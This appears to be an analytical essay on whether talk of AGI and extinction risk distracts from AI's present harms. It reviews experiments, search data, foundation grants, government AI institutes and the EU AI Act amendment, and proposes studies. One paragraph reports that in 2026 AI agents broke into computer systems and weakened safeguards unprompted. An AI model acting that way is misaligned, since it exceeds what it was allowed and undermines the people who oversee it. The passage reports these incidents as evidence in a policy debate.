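In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) based a late version of the distraction claim on the record up to November 2025. He argued that AI had never shown sustained self-improvement and that people had conceived every major advance in its design, so fears of superintelligence were diverting policymakers from lost jobs and concentrated power. His concerns about jobs and power don't depend on that record, but his case for calling fears of superintelligence speculative does. AI has since begun to speed up AI research and, according to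 researchers at OpenAI, to contribute some of the ideas, though this is still well short of an intelligence explosion.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the critics are worried about scarce attention. He argues that hardly anyone says we shouldn't discuss police incompetence because it distracts from police corruption, though newspapers have limited space for both. He suspects the two sides are competing for status. If the public takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously, people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky gain credibility on every subject, and people such as Gebru, who said they were wrong, lose it.

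Byrnes is guessing at motives, and there is a simpler explanation for the difference. People who complain about the police think incompetence and corruption are both real, whereas many of Gebru's allies think rogue superintelligence is a fantasy. It makes sense to call a fantasy a distraction without saying the same of a second real problem. If Byrnes is right, he has still conceded a good deal, because he agrees that one side gains credibility, and so the standing to define the problem, at the other's expense.

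### Risks that don't wait for AGI

The dispute depends on dividing AI's dangers into present and future ones, a division Buolamwini never accepted. In Strickland's *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, she said that the "x-risk" she worried about was "being excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. She included two dangers that don't require superintelligence: weapons that choose whom to kill, and software that kills people slowly by denying them health care or housing.

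Some people who fear an AI catastrophe also argue that AGI talk is a distraction. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that debates about AGI lead people to ignore what narrower systems could do much sooner. A model that is superhuman at biology and mediocre at everything else could help someone design a new disease. Anyone who thinks AGI is far away may wrongly conclude that such dangers are far away too. The neglected risk here is another possible catastrophe, distinct from both biased software and rogue superintelligence.

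In 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems and weakened safeguards without anyone asking them to. Before then, critics could list loss of control among the speculative risks, as El Louadi did. These incidents are current harms, and they are also small examples of what people who fear AGI had warned about. A rule requiring companies to report such incidents promptly would help the owner of a hacked database now and might give early warning of something worse.

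The division remains despite the incidents, because extinction is still only a possibility and the remedies still differ. For example, better containment of AI agents would not help someone the police arrested because of a false facial recognition match.

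## Evidence on whether AGI talk distracts

Hardly anyone had tested the distraction claim when Swoboda and colleagues called it largely unsupported in January 2025. Three months later, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, published *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The study tested whether people who have just read that AI might wipe out humanity worry less about the harm it does now.

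### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran three studies with 10,800 participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person took part in only one study. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Each study had four groups. Three of them each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

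Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it, which mixes likelihood with capability. In the second, they therefore rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they answered all three questions.

If reading about extinction distracts people, the group that did so should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. These are the differences between the two groups:

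| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
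| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *p*-values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, on average about 3.5 would pass the usual 5% test by luck (69 × 0.05). The adjustment makes the test harder to pass.

The headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. Six of the seven differences for immediate harms are positive, although only the first study's +0.18 is clearly distinguishable from chance. If anything, reading a frightening story about one danger from AI may make people slightly more worried about the others.

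The exception is the −0.42 in the second study. Its adjusted *p*-value of 0.051 just misses the conventional cutoff of 0.05, but a value of 0.049 would have been only slightly stronger evidence. The effect is also what one would expect if privacy problems seem trivial next to doomsday, as a post on a medical ethics blog had warned.

A better reason to doubt it is that the larger third study found +0.11. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the unadjusted *p*-value of 0.45, runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.4. That rules out a fall as big as 0.42 among the Americans in the third study, but not a small one. Half of the people in the second study were British, so there could also be an effect in Britain that could not have been detected in the third study.

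The question about impact may not have worked well either. On average, people rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, which is odd because existential risks could end humanity. Some may have pictured the most plausible version of each danger, or given a high number to anything that sounded bad.

### What the experiments leave open

Each participant saw a few headlines once, so the study can't show the effect of repeated exposure. Someone who reads about extinction every week for two years might become more worried about AI in general, or might get bored of the subject.

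The evidence about distraction also consists of opinions. A participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a senator has to choose which one to hold a hearing on. Hoes and Gilardi measured some other outcomes, including whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but they used the ratings to test the distraction claim.

The headlines were about existential risk, not AGI as such, so the experiments don't test the complaint that people use the promise of AGI to excuse present damage. Testing that would require showing people headlines about AGI's promised benefits, then asking whether those benefits justify the damage.

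A less obvious problem is that the experiments compare people who read about extinction with people who read nothing. A newspaper that puts extinction on its front page usually drops some other story. If the dropped story is about a wrongful arrest, readers lose the chance to learn about it, even if the extinction story doesn't change how they feel about police software. The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about current harms, but they don't test whether extinction stories displace other stories, grants or laws.

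### Grunewald's five kinds of evidence

Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, looked for that kind of displacement in 2023, a few months after that spring's warnings about extinction. His review covered policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and a parallel with climate change, and he considered none of the five conclusive on its own. He disclosed that his work was closer to the side that worries about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues relied on his review for much of their verdict.

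On **policy**, his main example was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more speculative dangers. Joy Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". The AI Safety Summit that Britain held a few days later is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation, which is a fair answer only if those bodies actually did so.

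The critics gained followers faster after the warnings than before, and Meredith Whittaker, Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan all had sudden jumps. This is evidence that talk of extinction didn't silence them, and it may have helped them, since a reporter covering a warning often wants someone to dispute it. But people may have followed them for their views on extinction, and a follower count can't show whether anyone then read about biased software.

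For **searches**, Grunewald used a causal model in which general interest in AI drives interest in both existential risk and current harms, and estimated how interest in existential risk affects interest in current harms after controlling for general interest. A rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for "copyright" and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero.

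The model is weak because it works only if nothing else affects both kinds of search. If a Senate hearing on extinction and deepfakes raised searches for both, the model would attribute the rise in deepfake searches to interest in extinction, when the hearing caused both. An error like this could easily hide real displacement. The one clear fall, in searches for "copyright", is also hard to interpret because most people who search for that word aren't thinking about AI. Grunewald also found that interest in existential risk slightly *reduced* searches for Paul Christiano, a researcher known for trying to prevent it, which is a sign of how noisy the estimates are. He admitted that the model was inaccurate and called the results weak evidence.

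On grants, he pointed out that the Algorithmic Justice League and Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, had both received major grants in 2023, and that ten American foundations had announced more than $200 million for work on current harms that November. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so it was too early to rule out a slower decline in funding.

The climate parallel is the least conclusive. Grunewald did not accept the argument that the complaint about AI must be mistaken because nobody complains about climate change distracting from older environmental problems. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of all deaths, so a campaigner for clean air might well resent the attention climate change gets. Exposure to dirty air has fallen in richer countries anyway, but it might have fallen faster if people had never campaigned about climate change.

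### Share, level and what would have happened otherwise

Most of Grunewald's evidence is about whether attention to current harms went up or down, not about its *share* of the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that newspapers publish 100 stories about AI's current harms and 10 about AGI in one year, then 150 of each the next:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stories about current harms | 100 | 150 |
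| Stories about AGI | 10 | 150 |
| Share about current harms | 100 ÷ 110 = 91% | 150 ÷ 300 = 50% |

Current harms now get a smaller share of coverage, even though the number of stories about them grew by half, from 100 to 150. The effect of AGI talk depends on how many of these stories there would have been without it. If there would have been 200, AGI talk displaced 50, but if there would have been 120, it added 30. Stories might have been added because editors who had hired an AI reporter to cover AGI also assigned that reporter stories about current harms.

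This is a particular problem for evidence from 2023, because ChatGPT had come out at the end of November 2022 and interest in nearly everything about AI was going to grow. AGI could have drawn a lot of attention away from current harms even if attention to those harms rose over the year.

The share matters more when the total is fixed, as with a committee's hearing days or an agency's budget. Knowing how committees and agencies divided their time and money would be much more useful than another count of articles.

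### Where the money went

Foundations have since promised more money to address current harms. Ten of them announced a joint programme called Humanity AI in the week of 15 October 2025, according to eWeek's *Humanity AI Pledges $500M to Put People at Center of AI Revolution* (2025). The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes the $500 million as a five-year commitment, an average of $100 million a year, for work on subjects such as democracy, education, labour and the arts.

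The money has been slower to arrive. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports that the pooled fund's first grants, announced in May 2026, came to $8 million, with another $10 million set aside for an open call. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $3 million for a project, led by the research institute Data & Society, on how communities can have a say over AI. Nine organisations got $500,000 each, and Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* names the AI Now Institute and DAIR among them. So two of the groups that have complained most about distraction can still raise money, though they might have raised more without AGI talk.

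Funding for research on catastrophic risk grew as well. FAR.AI, a research organisation that works on the safety of advanced AI, obtained more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That single organisation received nearly four times Humanity AI's first $8 million. The figures are not quite comparable, because FAR.AI's is a year of commitments and Humanity AI's is the first payment from a much larger pledge. A proper total for either side is hard to find. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a survey of who pays for safety research, had to rely on the grants that funders make public.

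Even reliable funding totals would show only which cause has more money. Evidence of displacement would be a funder that moved money from one cause to the other, and the published lists of funders don't suggest one. FAR.AI names Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters, and none of the three is among the ten foundations behind Humanity AI.

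AGI talk may even have helped its critics raise money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's headline, *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence*, states the funders' motive, and people worry about that influence partly because the companies claim to be building AGI. If this funding displaced other work, that work may have been outside AI. The Mellon Foundation mainly supports the arts and humanities, so money it spends on AI might otherwise have gone to a museum.

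### What government institutes are for

Government AI institutes are a better place to look for distraction, because each has a limited staff and a list of subjects set by its government. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would work on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Four months later the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

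The British decision looks like what the critics had predicted, since a public body explicitly set bias aside to work on more dramatic risks. But fraud and child sexual abuse are current harms too, so the institute was choosing among current harms as well as between current and future ones. The timing also makes extinction talk a weaker explanation, because both governments were by then talking less about extinction and more about growth and national security. A change of government also explains the end of Biden's executive order. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, including both the parts about bias and the parts about catastrophe.

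The European Union's AI Office already supervised general-purpose models, the kind most often linked to AGI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act of 2024, also puts the office in charge of many products that companies build on their own models, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The stated reason for including the platforms is their potential to cause "complex and large societal harms". The office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including law enforcement and border control.

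On paper, this gives an office set up to deal with powerful models more responsibility for ordinary products. Whether it helps people harmed by those products depends on staffing. The regulation calls for the European Commission to provide enough permanent experts but doesn't set a number. If the office's duties doubled and its staff stayed the same, it would have to neglect some of its work.

### One law that added a protection and postponed others

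Critics expect displacement to do the most damage in lawmaking. Swoboda and colleagues replied with the example of California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He objected that it might burden the state's companies and that it overlooked smaller models, which could be just as dangerous. In the autumn of 2025 he signed laws on both present harms and catastrophic risks. One requires companies that offer chatbot companions to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and another requires the biggest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. The legislature evidently had time for both, though nobody knows which other bills it might have passed.

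The amendment to the EU's AI Act is more informative because it strengthened protection against one current harm and delayed protection against several others.

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, often called "nudification" apps, and those that make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable result and its maker hasn't taken reasonable precautions. It took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), less than seven months after negotiators agreed on it.

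The ban was fairly clearly a response to a scandal in which people used Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to undress women and children in photographs. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* places it "in the wake of the Grok scandal". Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, called the ban a key part of its mandate, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. So European legislators could act quickly on a current harm while AGI was constantly in the news. But this harm had shocking pictures and obvious victims. A woman whose job application a biased program has rejected may never find out, so there is no scandal to prompt legislators to act.

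The same law postponed the rules that would protect her. The AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education, border control and biometric identification. These duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI built into products such as toys and lifts will follow in August 2028. Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. While the law was still a proposal, Felix Bieker and Katherine Nolan warned in *European AI FOMO* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that developers would rush abusive products to market before the deadline.

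The official explanation for the delay is that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply weren't ready, and neither were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Agence Europe also reports that the standards were missing. The official explanation doesn't involve AGI. The missing standards and unprepared authorities explain why some delay was attractive, but legislators could have chosen a shorter one or paid to get the standards finished.

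Competitiveness was another motive. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the law as part of a campaign to make Europe's economy more competitive. The Council of the EU traces that campaign to two reports on the economy by former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. Germany pushed hard to have machinery taken out of the AI Act, and succeeded. Amnesty International's *EU*, a joint statement with other rights groups, argues that the deal will encourage more industry lobbying.

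Bieker and Nolan's explanation does involve AGI. They think the Commission suffered from "AI FOMO", a fear of missing out on the growth AI is supposed to bring. In 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the industry's claim that AI would soon reason as well as people. That year the Commission withdrew a planned AI liability law and then proposed the delay. More than 70 scientists signed a letter asking her to retract a remark that AI would approach human reasoning "next year", according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. By November the letter had more than 200 signatures. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, found similar language in the AI Continent plan, where the Commission expects the next models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence".

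These documents prove that AGI talk had reached policymakers, but not that it changed the policy. The Council lists ten packages of simplified rules since February 2025, on subjects including farming, chemicals and cars. Belief in AGI doesn't explain looser rules on chemicals, and the AI Act would probably have been on the list without it. "FOMO" could also mean a fear of missing out on ordinary chatbots and factory software. Comparing the packages would be one way to check. If belief in AGI made a difference, the Commission should have been willing to give up more protection on AI than on chemicals, after allowing for the missing standards.

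If Bieker and Nolan are right, though, the promise of AGI, rather than the fear of extinction that Hoes and Gilardi tested, weakened the law. The official reasons for the delay don't mention extinction.

### A study that could find displacement

A convincing study would have to change the amount of AGI talk without changing anything else, and then measure something in limited supply. This is difficult but possible. In 2017 the political scientist Gary King and two colleagues published an experiment in which 48 American news outlets, most of them small, ran stories on an agreed subject in one of two weeks, chosen at random. Because the week was random, the researchers could attribute the rise in online discussion that followed to the stories.

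The same method would work for AGI. Outlets would agree to run a set of stories about AGI in a randomly chosen week, and the researchers would count what else they published. Suppose the outlets publish 10 stories about AGI and 100 about current harms in an ordinary week, but 40 about AGI and 90 about current harms in a chosen week. The 30 extra stories about AGI would have displaced 10 about current harms, or one for every three. If the outlets instead published 105 stories about current harms in the chosen week, the AGI stories would have increased coverage of current harms. The study should run for months, in case editors merely postpone the other stories by a week.

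Newspapers are easier to study, but the critics care more about people who control budgets. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* surveyed American local officials in 2022 and 2023, so such people can be surveyed. Researchers could randomly assign officials to a briefing on AGI, biased software or an unrelated subject, then ask each to divide a fixed sum among several problems. Unlike a rating out of ten, a fixed sum forces people to take money from one problem to give it to another. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* used a similar question, asking members of the public to set priorities for limited resources.

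The best way to test for distraction in legislation may be to study the fellowships that place people worried about AI catastrophes in congressional offices. If more offices want fellows than a programme can supply, it could choose among them by lottery. Researchers could then compare how many bills and hearings on discrimination, fraud and surveillance the offices with and without fellows worked on over the next two years. The lottery is needed because a senator who asks for a fellow is probably already interested in AGI, which would bias a comparison with offices that didn't ask. There might be only a few dozen offices, so the study could detect a large effect but would probably miss a small one.

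Such a study should also count each kind of harm separately. Europe introduced a ban on sexual deepfakes but delayed protections against biased hiring software, and a single total for "current harms" would have hidden that difference.
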